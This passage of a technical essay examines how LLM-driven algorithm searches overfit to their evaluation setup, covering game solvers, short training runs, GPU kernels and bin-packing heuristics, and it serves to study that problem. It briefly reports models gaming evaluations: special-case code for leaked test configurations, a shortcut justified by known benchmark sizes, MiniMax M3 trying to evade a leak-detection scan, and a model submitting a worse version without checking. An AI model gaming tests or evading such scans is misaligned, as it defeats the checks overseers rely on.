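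VAD-CFR's optimism weight, $1/(1+t/100)$, has the same form, with an exponent of 1 and 100 in place of 5,000, so it may be subject to the same bias. However, Wu and colleagues also found that the bias disappears on their test function when there is no noise. The CFR runs are deterministic, so their explanation doesn't transfer directly to the games. CFR has a different source of instability, since each player's best action keeps changing as the opponent adapts. Experiments are needed to determine whether this produces a similar bias.

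Wu and colleagues warned that a learned algorithm can contain a hidden schedule even if it has no explicit learning rate. One response is to give the algorithm its horizon as an input. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) added two inputs to a learned rule for training agents by trial and error: the fraction of training completed, $n/N$, and the logarithm of the total length, $\log N$. They trained the rule on simple grid worlds with varying training lengths. On new environments, the modified rule gave better final results than the version without these inputs at every length they tested.

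The extra inputs helped only when Jackson and colleagues scored the rule after the agent's whole training run. They did this with evolution strategies, a method that tries random variations of the rule and scores each one, and the rule learned to use the time information. When they instead improved the rule with gradients computed over short windows of training, it did not use that information.

A second rule was trained on a single environment with a single length, so they left out $\log N$, which never varied. A search loop for game solvers would have the same problem. Passing $T$ to the evolved functions would allow a threshold of $T/2$, but if every scored run lasted 1,000 iterations, $T/2$ would score the same as a fixed threshold of 500, so the search would not favor it.

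### Five-minute training runs

Many AI research agents now work with a fixed and very short horizon. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described autoresearch, a setup in which a coding agent repeatedly edits the training script of a small language model and keeps the changes that lower its loss. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reproduces instructions for this task, under which training always lasts five minutes. The agent may change almost everything else in the script, including the model's size and learning-rate schedule. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) also gives every experiment five minutes.

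Shorter runs let a search try more candidates. In 20 hours of GPU time, it can test 60 candidates for 20 minutes each or 12 for 100 minutes each. But the length of the run also determines which candidates look good. *AutoScientists* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating agents, reports seven improvements found under the 300-second limit, some of which work by fitting more training steps into that time. The gain should last in longer runs if the extra steps come from faster code, but may not if they come from smaller batches. Another of the seven nearly doubled the model's size, from 50 to 94 million parameters, and the best size for five minutes of training may not be the best for five hours.

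In ordinary tuning, the best configuration can change with the time limit on training. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) tuned neural networks that simulate physical systems, with a limit of 12 hours per run. When it repeated the search on one task with a 36-hour limit, a different configuration won and the error fell by a factor of 4.7. That factor combines the effects of longer training and the new configuration, and both winners were still improving when they reached their time limits.

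*Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) reports a similar switch in looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. With a short training budget, sending the training signal back through fewer of these passes worked best, at a learning rate of 0.016. With a long budget, more passes and a rate of 0.008 worked best.

Karpathy's own results are more encouraging. His agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. According to Fortune (2026), the same changes sped up a larger model's training by 11%. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a secondhand account, adds that the larger model had 24 layers instead of 12 and that the time it took to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The speedup is evidence that the changes transfer, but it measures all 20 together, so some of them may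 have stopped helping or even done harm at the larger size.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of longer training in *Auto-Research Arena*, which adapted Karpathy's setup to ten-minute runs. They searched for programs that reach a given quality with the least training time, the least data or the fewest updates. They then retrained two winning programs for each of these three goals from scratch for 60 minutes, along with the program the searches had started from.

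The winners held their lead well beyond ten minutes. One of them needed 30 minutes to reach a quality that took the starting program almost 48. The four winners with a reported crossover lost their lead between minute 42 and minute 51. After 60 minutes, all six were behind, needing between 0.9365 and 0.9765 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program.

Chen and colleagues blame the learning-rate schedules. In one program, the learning rate falls to zero at about minute 24. The program scored 0.9647 at both minute 30 and minute 60, because a model with a learning rate of zero no longer changes. In another, the rate drops to 2% of its original value by about minute 27, and the model improves only slowly afterwards.

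The lead at minute 30 may also be partly an artifact of these schedules. Lowering the learning rate usually brings a quick drop in loss, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The winners had already gone through that drop by minute 30, while the starting program may still have been training at a high rate.

The ideas in the winning programs carried over to longer training better than the programs themselves did. Chen and colleagues gave the discoveries from their short searches to an agent that could combine and change them, and allowed up to an hour of training per candidate. None of the 56 working candidates in the first round beat the starting program. By the end, 203 of 305 had, and the best reached 0.9112 bits per byte with the same number of parameters. Among other things, the agent changed how the model divides its capacity between layers and replaced one processing step in each layer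 with two half-sized ones. These changes helped at one hour only after a new search had selected and adjusted them at that length, so the new design's scored horizon is now one hour.

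## What the model was told and what selection adds

In a footnote to the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues wrote that the language model had produced the threshold of 500 "without knowing the fixed 1000-iteration evaluation horizon". The revised version's discussion of the warm start omits this remark. If the remark is correct, it rules out the most obvious suspicion, that the model knew it had 1,000 iterations and halved them.

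The printed prompt supports the footnote. It casts the model as an expert in game theory, describes the data structure that stores the regrets, lists the three editable parts, and gives the main goal, "to speed up convergence to low-exploitable strategies". Neither the prompt nor the alternative instructions that the system mixed in at random include a number of iterations. Li and colleagues printed a template with an empty slot for earlier programs that had performed well, so the prompts in the actual run contained more. But the same model wrote those programs, also without being told the horizon.

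The footnote covers what the model knew when it wrote the number, but not why the number survived selection. There are signs that the horizon influenced the code anyway. The second search scored programs after 100 iterations, and its prompt doesn't mention a horizon either, yet the winning program's schedule ends at iteration 75. In both searches, then, a constant fell between half and three quarters of the way through a run whose length wasn't in the prompt.

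An early trial on a partly different set of games produced another algorithm, AOD-CFR, with three settings that change gradually until iteration 500. One of them, the exponent that makes later iterations count more in the average, rises from 1 to 5. AOD-CFR has no warm start, but in a 1,000-iteration run these weights leave the first 500 iterations with less than 2% of the total weight. A few constants in three programs could still be a coincidence, or values the model tends to produce.

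### Four routes from the setup to the code

Information about a test can reach the generated code through the prompt, evaluator code or logs that the model can read, the scores, and possibly the model's training.

Gallego (2026) tested the effect of the prompt directly in *Gaming Without an Attacker*. Three language models rewrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip, for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. The loop kept a new version only if it scored better on a few configurations, such as particular grid sizes, and Gallego tested the final version on one held-out configuration. For three of the tasks, the description given to the model revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and some winning programs contained a separate fast path for it. Gallego then reran these tasks with and without the leaked details. Four of the fast paths disappeared when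 the details were removed. In one task, the winner's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting program.

Logs can reveal as much about the evaluation setup as a prompt can. After each attempt, Gallego's models received the speed and correctness of their program on every scored configuration. GPT-5.5 wrote "since the benchmark sizes are already known" to justify a shortcut for grids of width 256. The printed prompt for the game-solving search contains no evaluator code or logs. However, if the completed prompts included the scores of earlier programs, a model could have roughly estimated the number of iterations from those scores and the known convergence rate of CFR+.

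Scores can shape the code even if the model never sees them, because they determine which programs survive. One of Gallego's cases comes close to showing this. Claude Opus 4.7 sped up a subroutine with small lookup tables. The scored mode needs three copies of the subroutine, and the program ran 2.1 times as fast as before. The held-out mode needs fifteen, which overflow the chip's fastest memory, and the program ran at about a third of its original speed. The model never mentioned the held-out mode in ten rounds of reasoning. The new code doesn't test for any configuration, so a reader would see nothing suspicious in it.

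Across all tasks, 53 winning programs beat the starting program by at least 5% on the scored configurations, and 16 of them failed to do so on the held-out one. Gallego attributes two of the 16 failures to hardware limits that left no room for a gain. Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces this kind of fitting, but the experiments don't quite isolate selection, because the models knew which configurations were scored.

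The fourth route, prior knowledge, is only a hypothesis for VAD-CFR. Runs of 1,000 iterations are customary in CFR research, so a model trained on that literature might write 500 to suit that length without any hint. Or 500 may be a number that programmers often choose for a burn-in. Models do bring in customary values. In one of Gallego's tasks, a model added, unprompted, a special case for the hash width used by a standard signature scheme. One could measure how often Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 500 by sampling a few hundred first drafts from the game-solving prompt before any scoring.

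### A threshold takes about three bits

Suppose a model has no information about the horizon and picks its warm start at random from the ten values 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. After 44 such proposals, the chance that at least one used 500 is above 99%. The model doesn't need information about which value is best, because the evaluator's scores can identify it.

Picking out one of ten threshold values takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information. Picking the best of 300 programs supplies up to $\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$ bits about the test, and a search loop makes such choices repeatedly. A comparison between two programs supplies at most one bit. If performance rises to a single peak and then falls as the threshold grows, four well-chosen comparisons between neighboring thresholds are enough to find the best of ten.

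These are upper limits. In a real search, two programs usually differ in several ways, and one may crash, so most comparisons give little information about any particular constant. Even so, a search could supply the roughly 53 bits needed to fix all sixteen constants of VAD-CFR, with ten options for each. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), this kind of search takes tens of thousands of model calls per run. If a run made 10,000 comparisons and only one in a hundred yielded a useful bit, the total would still be 100 bits, more than the 53 needed.

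The game-solving evaluator is also unusually sensitive because it has no randomness, so it can rank two programs correctly however close their scores are. In the toy model of averaging, thresholds of 400 and 600 do only about 2% worse than 500 at a horizon of 1,000. An exact evaluator detects that difference in a single run, while a noisy one would need many.

Withholding the horizon from the prompt therefore stops the model from copying 500 into an algorithm, but selection can still arrive at that number by favoring algorithms that fit the horizon.

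### Many games, one horizon

Adding more games to the scoring set is the natural remedy for overfitting, but it doesn't help with the horizon. Suppose that a threshold's measured advantage differs from its advantage across all the uses people care about for two independent reasons. One part of the difference depends on the horizon and has variance $\sigma_K^2$, and the other depends on the game and has variance $\sigma_G^2$. If the evaluator runs $m$ games at each of $n$ horizons, the variance of the measured advantage is

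$$\frac{\sigma_K^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{m}$$

If the variance across games and the variance across horizons are both 1, an average over four games at one horizon has a variance of 1.25. Using 400 games reduces this only to 1.0025, because there is still only one horizon. Using the same four games at each of five horizons reduces it to 0.45.

Testing after the search has the same limit. VAD-CFR's 14 held-out games can expose a constant that suits only the four scoring games, but not one that suits only 1,000 iterations.

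Held-out tests that vary the right property can still miss overfitting if the new values are easy to guess. Two of Gallego's tasks simulate physical systems on a grid, and GPT-5.5's winners contained special cases for widths that are powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024. The held-out tests revealed these special cases only because Gallego had chosen widths that are not powers of two, 192 and 1,536.

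### Keeping the best of many scores

Selecting the candidate with the best score inflates that score even if no constant is tied to the test. If $n$ candidates are equally good and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score exceeds the true value on average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The average excess is about $1.54\sigma$ for 10 candidates, $2.51\sigma$ for 100 and $3.24\sigma$ for 1,000.

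Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that comes from luck is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

When luck and quality vary equally, half of the lead is luck.

$\sigma$ depends on the evaluator and can be very large when a language model does the grading. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), which used OpenEvolve for problems in combinatorics, reports that repeated grades for one unchanged program covered the full range of possible grades. Programs that got a high grade by chance then interfered with the search.

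In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can improve an agent's harness, the code that supplies a model with tools and instructions. In one run, three evaluations of an identical harness differed by up to 2.2 points out of 100. These scores suggest a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, though three values are too few for a reliable estimate. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions would look about 2.4 points better than it is. The model in charge of that run made the opposite mistake when it attributed a later drop of 4.3 points mostly to noise, did not check, and submitted the worse version.

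In the game-solving search, repeating an evaluation gives the same score, so $\sigma$ instead measures how far a program's average over the four scoring games differs from its average over all the games that matter. Using more scoring games would reduce $\sigma$. The problem is also smaller than it would be with the same number of unrelated candidates, because programs descended from a common parent share most of their code and so most of this error.

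A large search can make the final result worse. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares several ways of finding transformations that make neural networks learn more efficiently. It scores candidates after one pass through the training data and retrains the chosen ones for 20 passes. With one image classifier, brute-force search had the highest average score after one pass and the lowest average result after 20. According to the paper, when thousands of candidates have noisy scores, the top-scoring ones are mostly overrated, and the language models had fewer such flukes because they proposed only 10 to 270 candidates. But the paper didn't test random subsets of the brute-force candidates, so the language models' proposals may also have been better to begin with. And because candidates were scored after only one pass, brute-force search may have picked some that help mainly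 early in training.

### Reusing a holdout

Statisticians call the general problem adaptive data analysis. Someone tests an idea on a dataset, uses the result to choose the next idea, and tests that one on the same data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in *The reusable holdout* (2015) that held-out data loses its guarantees under this kind of reuse, and they proposed a partial remedy. Their method reports each result from the training data unless the held-out result is clearly different, in which case it reports the held-out result with random noise added. In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Both methods work by revealing less about the held-out data.

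Gallego applies this theory to search loops. Assume that the evaluator uses $N$ configurations drawn independently from the population of interest, that scores have a range of $B$, and that the search has received $k$ bits of feedback. With a probability of at least $1-\beta$, the winner's measured score then exceeds its true average by no more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

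For three configurations, ten rounds with one bit of feedback each and a confidence of 95%, $r$ is $1.33B$. That is larger than the whole range of scores, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing $r$ to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, or about 10,600 with 300 bits of feedback. Gallego's loop returned more detailed feedback, the exact speeds for every configuration, and at that rate ten rounds would need about 67,000 configurations.

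These are worst-case figures, but Gallego also proves that a search can reach inflation of this order using only comparisons of which of two programs scored higher. The construction sorts instances into groups and pairs the groups up. For each pair, the search tries a program that does better on one group and worse by the same amount on the other. By chance, the evaluator's sample usually contains more instances from one group than the other, so the comparison shows which version to keep. Combining the kept versions gives a program that scores higher than the original on the sample but is no better across the population. This works only if the programs can tell the groups apart, which is easy when the evaluator passes them the grid size or some other setting.

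The theory does not fully cover VAD-CFR, because every method of this kind protects conclusions about the population the data came from, and neither the games nor the horizon was randomly sampled. Adding noise to the scores or requiring a larger margin would make a search less likely to fit the quirks of the four games, but the search would still favor what works best at iteration 1,000.

### What a paper should disclose

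Readers can judge how far selection may have shaped a program only if they know what the model could read, how many candidates competed and who made the final choice. Li and colleagues disclose most of this for VAD-CFR:

| Item | VAD-CFR |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Template and alternative wordings printed, but no completed prompt from the run |
| What the model knew about the evaluator | Horizon withheld, according to the first version |
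| Scored horizon | 1,000 iterations |
| Number of candidates | Not given |
| Independent runs | One |
| Choice of the final program | Best average on the four scoring games |

The number of candidates is the most serious omission, because without it nobody can estimate how much of the winning score is luck. The completed prompt and the history of the threshold would also be useful. Habit is the more likely explanation for the threshold of 500 if it was the first value the model wrote, but selection is more likely if the search went through 100, 200 and 350 first.

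Li and colleagues chose which parts of VAD-CFR to keep in the simplified version, WOP-CFR, after seeing how removing each part affected the held-out games. Those games therefore aren't fully held out for WOP-CFR. This probably caused little overfitting, because keeping or dropping each of five parts allows 32 combinations, so the choice can have used only about five bits of information from those games.

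*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolves programs that divide up the capacity of a mobile network. Each search made 64 proposals and returned the valid program with the best score on 16 recorded traffic traces, and the experiment repeated every search ten times. These details fit in one sentence and are enough for a reader to work out the scale of the selection.

Repeated runs matter for comparing search methods too. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three search strategies on five tasks, using many combinations of starting points and run lengths. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single starting point was best with forty. Papers in this field usually report one run at one budget.

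Huang and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to Li and colleagues on what the model may read. In Evo-Bench, the model that improves the harness can see the expected answers, full logs and scores for 160 validation tasks, and it can use the web. Huang and colleagues argue that a model needs this access to diagnose failures. Its prompt also gives the goal, the starting score and the remaining budget. The model cannot access the scoring code, and it can edit only the harness and a scratch area. The agent under test gets a read-only copy of the harness and each task without its answer.

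Because the model can see the answers, a high validation score proves little, so the benchmark relies on 448 held-out tasks. These are used only after the harness is frozen, and the model gets no feedback from them. Huang and colleagues also scanned the logs for leaked answers and found that one model, MiniMax M3, had tried to evade the scan.

This separation guards against overfitting to the tasks but not to the run length. Every attempt at a task can use at most 300 steps and one hour. In one run, the best harness included a planner that budgets the agent's steps. If such a planner worked well only with a 300-step limit, testing on the held-out tasks would not reveal this.

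## How evolved algorithms do on unseen instances

An evolved algorithm can score worse on unseen instances for two reasons. Part of its winning score is luck, which won't carry over to new instances from the same source. If the new instances come from a different source, the algorithm's constants and mechanisms may also not suit them.

Let $\hat{L}$ be the algorithm's lead over a baseline on the scoring instances, $L_P$ its average lead over all instances from the same source, and $L_Q$ its average lead over instances from another source. Then

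$$\hat{L} - L_Q = (\hat{L} - L_P) + (L_P - L_Q)$$

The first bracket is the selection loss and the second is the domain loss. Scoring candidates on more instances from the same source reduces the selection loss but not the domain loss. The formula uses leads over a baseline because raw scores also fall when the new instances are harder for every algorithm.

### A packing rule with ten thresholds

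Much of the evidence on domain loss comes from online bin packing, one of the problems on which Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried FunSearch. Items arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin immediately, without knowing which items will follow. The aim is to use as few bins as possible, all of the same capacity. Two rules that contain no constants are First Fit, a classic rule that puts each item into the earliest bin with room for it, and Best Fit, which puts it into the fullest bin with room.

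For one of its searches, FunSearch scored candidates on 20 instances with 120 items each. Item sizes were random whole numbers from 20 to 100, and the bins had a capacity of 150. In condensed form, the winning function scores a bin like this:

```python
def score(room, item):
    left = room - item            # space left once the item is in
    if left <= 2:  return 4
    if left <= 3:  return 3
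    if left <= 5:  return 2
    if left <= 7:  return 1
    if left <= 9:  return 0.9
    if left <= 12: return 0.95
    if left <= 15: return 0.97
    if left <= 21: return 0.98    # three branches (18, 20, 21) in the original
    return 0.99
```

The program puts the item into the bin with the highest score and breaks ties in favor of the earliest bin.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what this function does in practice. An empty bin is always available, and since no item is larger than 100, it would have at least 50 units left after taking the item, which scores 0.99. Bins that would have 8 to 21 units left score less, so the program always picks a bin that will have either at most 7 units left or at least 22. Five of the ten thresholds (9, 12, 15, 18 and 20) therefore never affect a decision, like the unused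 limits in VAD-CFR.

The rule works because no item is smaller than 20 units. A bin with 22 units left may still take another item, but 15 units left would be wasted. On 1,000 instances with 500 items each, the function used an average of 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit.

The threshold of 21 therefore makes sense only in relation to the smallest item size. If sizes started at 5, a bin with 15 units left could still take more items, and the function would open new bins unnecessarily.

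The effect of the thresholds also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the same sizes and capacities are recorded in millimeters instead of centimeters, so that every number is ten times larger. First Fit and Best Fit make the same choices, but the leftover space that the evolved function scores is now always a multiple of ten. A perfect fit still scores 4, leftovers of 10 and 20 score below 0.99, and leftovers of 30 or more score exactly 0.99. Apart from perfect fits and leftovers of 10 or 20, the function now behaves like First Fit, which does worse than Best Fit on these instances. Rescaling the payoffs of a game affects VAD-CFR in a similar way.

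### More items than in the search

In bin packing, the horizon is the number of items. The evolved function leaves space in bins for later items, which is wasted if the items run out. Herrmann and Pallez found that Best Fit outperforms the evolved function on instances with fewer than about 90 items, not far below the 120 that FunSearch used.

With more items, the function's lead grows. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, measured how many more bins each rule uses than a simple lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity. For item sizes from 20 to 100, they report:

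| Number of items | Best Fit | Evolved function |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |

On instances about eight times as long as those used in the search, the lead is nearly five times as large. The algorithm clearly transfers to longer instances because none of its thresholds depends on the number of items, and partly filled bins get more chances to fill up. By contrast, the warm start in VAD-CFR lasts a fixed number of iterations.

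The same happened with a second function, which FunSearch evolved on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that often resembles sizes in real scheduling problems. The search used five instances, each with 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 100. With 10,000 items, the function needs 0.37% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.00% for Best Fit.

### Twelve datasets from other sources

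These results all use item sizes from the distribution used in the search. Sim and colleagues tested five evolved rules and five human-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, most of them with item sizes and capacities very different from those in the search. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch. One came from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which evolves a plain-language description of each idea along with the code, and the other from a version of EoH that evolves only code.

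| Evolved rule | Item sizes in the search | Result on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, ten thresholds | 20 to 100, evenly spread | Second of ten overall, no outright win on any dataset |
| FunSearch, penalty formula | 20 to 100, evenly spread | Best on one dataset, near the bottom overall |
| FunSearch, Weibull | Weibull | Worst on every dataset |
| EoH | Weibull | Never best and never worst |
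| EoH, code only | Weibull | Fourth overall, best on the one Weibull dataset |

Best Fit came first overall, and was first or joint first on ten of the 12 datasets. On average, it used 5.85% more bins than the lower bound. The FunSearch function for Weibull sizes exceeded that bound by 113% and did best on only one of the 6,064 instances. On the distribution it was evolved for, its excess is about a tenth of Best Fit's.

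The ten-threshold function held up much better, even though its thresholds are absolute numbers. Its simplicity may explain this. When sizes and capacities are in the thousands, few bins fall between the thresholds, so the function mostly behaves like First Fit, which is a decent general rule. Its good ranking is then partly due to the thresholds rarely affecting its choices.

Sim and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of item order from that of item size. They used a conventional evolutionary algorithm to find item orders on which one rule beats all the others, and collected 100 such instances for each of nine rules, all with item sizes from 20 to 100. They then ran each rule on the 800 instances that favored one of the other eight. The FunSearch penalty formula came within 1% of the best result on 28% of these instances, the ten-threshold function on 20% and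 Best Fit on 12%. On the 12 independent datasets, the figures were 27%, 30% and 40% respectively. The two evolved rules thus did better than Best Fit on unfavorable item orders but worse when the item sizes changed.

### A threshold that appears nowhere in the code

Constants such as 7 and 21 are at least visible. The Weibull function from FunSearch contains no threshold at all. For an item of size $s$ and a bin with free space $b$, it computes

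$$f(s,b) = \frac{(c-b)^2}{s} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right)\left(\frac{b}{s}\right)^2$$

where $c$ is the largest free space in any bin. It then reverses the sign for every bin that the item wouldn't fill exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez, who are specialists in scheduling, couldn't explain this last step from the code.

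Herrmann and Pallez compared the evolved function's choices on 50,000 items with those of Worst Fit, a rule that always picks the emptiest bin with room. When neither rule opened a new bin, they usually chose the same one. But the evolved function often opened a new bin when Worst Fit would have left less than about 20 units free in an old one. In Herrmann and Pallez's summary, the function fills a bin exactly if it can, otherwise uses the emptiest bin if more than about 20 units would remain, and otherwise opens a new bin. The function departs from this summary fairly often.

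So two searches on different distributions arrived at nearly the same threshold, because both distributions contain few or no items smaller than 20. The number is visible in the first function's code, but in the second it results from squares, quotients and the order of the bins, so listing the program's constants would not reveal it. The lookup tables in Gallego's GPU kernel experiment were similar, since their code doesn't test for any particular configuration either.

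*EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the best published functions from eight earlier methods, all found by searches on Weibull-distributed item sizes, with larger bins. With 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, the FunSearch function's gap to the lower bound was 61.7%, compared with 1.2% for First Fit. About 80 bins are enough for such an instance, so First Fit used roughly one too many and the FunSearch function about 50 too many.

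The gap shrinks to 22.6% with 5,000 items and 12.1% with 10,000. Measured in bins, however, the excess rises from about 50 to about 90 and then to 97, so it seems to be leveling off. Most of the waste is therefore probably in bins that are still partly empty when the items run out. A bin of capacity 100 holds only two or three of these items, but a bin of capacity 500 holds about a dozen, so the function leaves many more bins partly empty until a good fit arrives. It therefore needs a longer run to make up for this waste when the bins are larger.

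Other published functions transferred well to larger bins. With 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, EoH's function had a gap of 0.44%, compared with 1.61% for Best Fit. At a capacity of 500, its advantage was smaller, 0.50% against 0.70%. With 10,000 items and a capacity of 200, six of the eight published functions beat Best Fit.

On instances with only 200 to 500 items, all eight did worse than Best Fit, even though the capacity was back at 100. EoH's function had a gap of 12.2%, nearly twice Best Fit's 6.3%. The item sizes also followed a slightly different distribution, so the small number of items may not be the only cause. But it probably mattered, because Herrmann and Pallez found the same weakness on short instances with the original distribution.

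### Two numbers that a user can set

Herrmann and Pallez replaced the evolved functions with a rule that has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. If the item would leave at most $a$ units in some bin, the rule picks the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise it considers the bins that would have at least $b$ units left and chooses among them by First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit. If there are none, it opens a new bin.

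For sizes from 20 to 100, the best setting was $a = 5$ and $b = 24$, which used 0.71% fewer bins than the ten-threshold function. For the Weibull sizes, $a = 1$ and $b = 21$ used 0.12% fewer bins than the FunSearch function and 3.39% fewer than Best Fit. Many nearby settings did almost as well. Tuning takes a few minutes on a laptop.

Herrmann and Pallez also tried other uniform and Weibull distributions, choosing new values of $a$ and $b$ for each one. Their rule beat all the evolved functions they tested. This comparison gives their rule an advantage, because nobody retuned the evolved functions for the new distributions. They acknowledge that their rule would be just as specialized with fixed values of $a$ and $b$. But the comparison shows that the idea of avoiding leftover spaces too small to fill does transfer, as long as $a$ and $b$ change with the item sizes.

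The two-parameter rule still has the weakness on short instances. It can also perform badly if the items are smaller than those it was set for. If every item is smaller than $b$, the rule may leave almost $b$ units empty in each bin, so it can need up to $c/(c-b)$ times the optimal number of bins, where $c$ is now the capacity. For $c = 150$ and $b = 24$, that is up to 19% more bins than the optimum.

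Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on packing items whose sizes follow these distributions. Previous studies mostly assumed that the distribution was unknown or that items could be arbitrarily small. Best Fit wasn't designed for any particular distribution, so part of the evolved functions' lead over it comes from advance knowledge of the distribution. A human who tuned a rule with the same knowledge beat Best Fit by slightly more than the evolved functions did.

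### Clustered and scattered customers

Changing the domain does not always cause such large losses. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A2DEPT*, present a search loop that writes complete solver programs instead of a single scoring function. One of their tests uses vehicle routing, in which several vehicles have to visit customers within fixed time windows. The customers are clustered, scattered at random, or a mixture of both. They evolved one solver for each of these three types and tested it on all three. The table gives the average gap to the reference solutions:

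| Solver evolved on | Clustered | Random | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered customers | 23.05% | 32.52% | 28.77% |
| Random customers | 24.37% | 28.40% | 26.07% |
| Mixed customers | 25.87% | 31.07% | 28.50% |

The solver evolved on clustered customers has a gap of 23.1% on clustered customers and 32.5% on random ones. Part of this rise may be because random maps are harder, since even the solver evolved on random customers has a gap of 28.4% on them. That would leave the 4.1-point difference between the two solvers on random customers as domain loss.

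On mixed customers, however, the solver evolved on random customers beats the one evolved on mixed customers by 2.4 points. If the search reliably found the best solver for each type, this could happen only through luck in the test instances. More likely, results vary between searches. In a related routing problem without time windows, repeated A2DEPT runs had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If runs vary as much here, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so the domain loss of 4.1 points could be mostly chance.

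Chen and colleagues conclude that their solvers learned strategies that transfer, since none performed drastically worse on a new type of map. This is a reasonable conclusion for the range of maps they tested. They also suggest that evolving whole solvers prevents overfitting from distribution-specific parameters, but the table can't show this because it includes no solvers that differ only in their parameters.

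Their tests on larger instances are stronger evidence of transfer. During the search, they scored each program on 16 artificial instances in four size classes and divided each result by instance size so that the largest instances would not dominate the average. For a facility-location problem, the largest of these had 200 possible sites and 200 customers, while the test instances, which came from an existing benchmark, had 1,000 of each. A2DEPT's solvers had an average gap of 11.5% on these test instances, compared with 14.1% for the best rival search method using the same language model.

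### Evolving a set of rules

Since one rule rarely suits every kind of instance, Liu and colleagues propose evolving a set of rules that complement one another. Their method, EoH-S, gives a set $H$ the score

$$F(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{h \in H} f_i(h)$$

where $f_i(h)$ is the gap of rule $h$ on instance $i$ and $m$ is the number of scoring instances. Only the best rule on each instance counts. A rule that is poor on average can therefore survive if it excels on a few instances where the others fail.

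The search keeps ten rules and creates ten new ones each round, sometimes by showing the language model the two rules whose results differ most across the instances. It then chooses ten of the twenty to keep, starting with the rule that has the best average and repeatedly adding whichever rule lowers $F$ the most. When Liu and colleagues instead chose the ten by average score, as is usual, the gap on the bin-packing instances rose from 3.26% to 3.73%, about the same as for the ten best rules from the strongest rival search in that comparison.

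On the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, the searches used clustered cities and the tests used evenly spread ones. With 50 cities, the best single rule from FunSearch had an average gap of 14.4%. Taking the best of ten FunSearch rules on each instance reduced this to 9.1%, and the ten EoH-S rules reached 4.0%. So about half of the improvement came from having ten rules to try, and the other half from choosing rules that complement one another. With 500 cities, more than twice the largest number in the search, EoH-S still did better, with a gap of 11.1% compared with 15.7% for FunSearch.

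A user who plans a tour can run all ten rules and keep the shortest result. This isn't possible in online bin packing, where the program has to place each item before it sees the next, so the user learns which rule was best only after the items are packed. The bin-packing results of EoH-S therefore measure what a perfect choice of rule could achieve. To match them, a user would need a way to pick the best rule in advance.

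Liu and colleagues also reran FunSearch with a broader scoring set of 128 instances, each with 200 to 2,000 items. With 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, the new functions had an average gap of 1.2%, compared with 61.7% for the published function. But they lost most of the published function's advantage over Best Fit with 10,000 items and a capacity of 200, where their gap was 1.52%, compared with 1.20% for the published function and 1.54% for Best Fit. The rerun also used a different language model and far fewer candidates, so the broader scoring set isn't the only possible reason for either change.

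### Retuning on five instances

Selection loss can occur even if every instance comes from the same source. Sim and colleagues retuned the constants of the evolved packing rules with irace, a standard tuning program, using 5,000 evaluations on five new instances from each rule's original distribution. This made the ten-threshold function much worse:

| Number of items | Best Fit | Original thresholds | Retuned thresholds |
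|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% | 5.71% |
| 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% | 6.06% |
| 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% | 5.54% |
| 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% | 5.16% |

Five instances are too few to choose these thresholds reliably. If each had 120 items, as in the original search, the five would need about 240 bins in total. A difference of one bin would change the average by about 0.4 points, and the function's lead over Best Fit at that length is only 0.5 points. A tuner that tries thousands of settings can easily find one that saves a bin by luck. But Sim and colleagues do not report the scores on the five tuning instances, so irace may also have failed to find a setting as good as the original.

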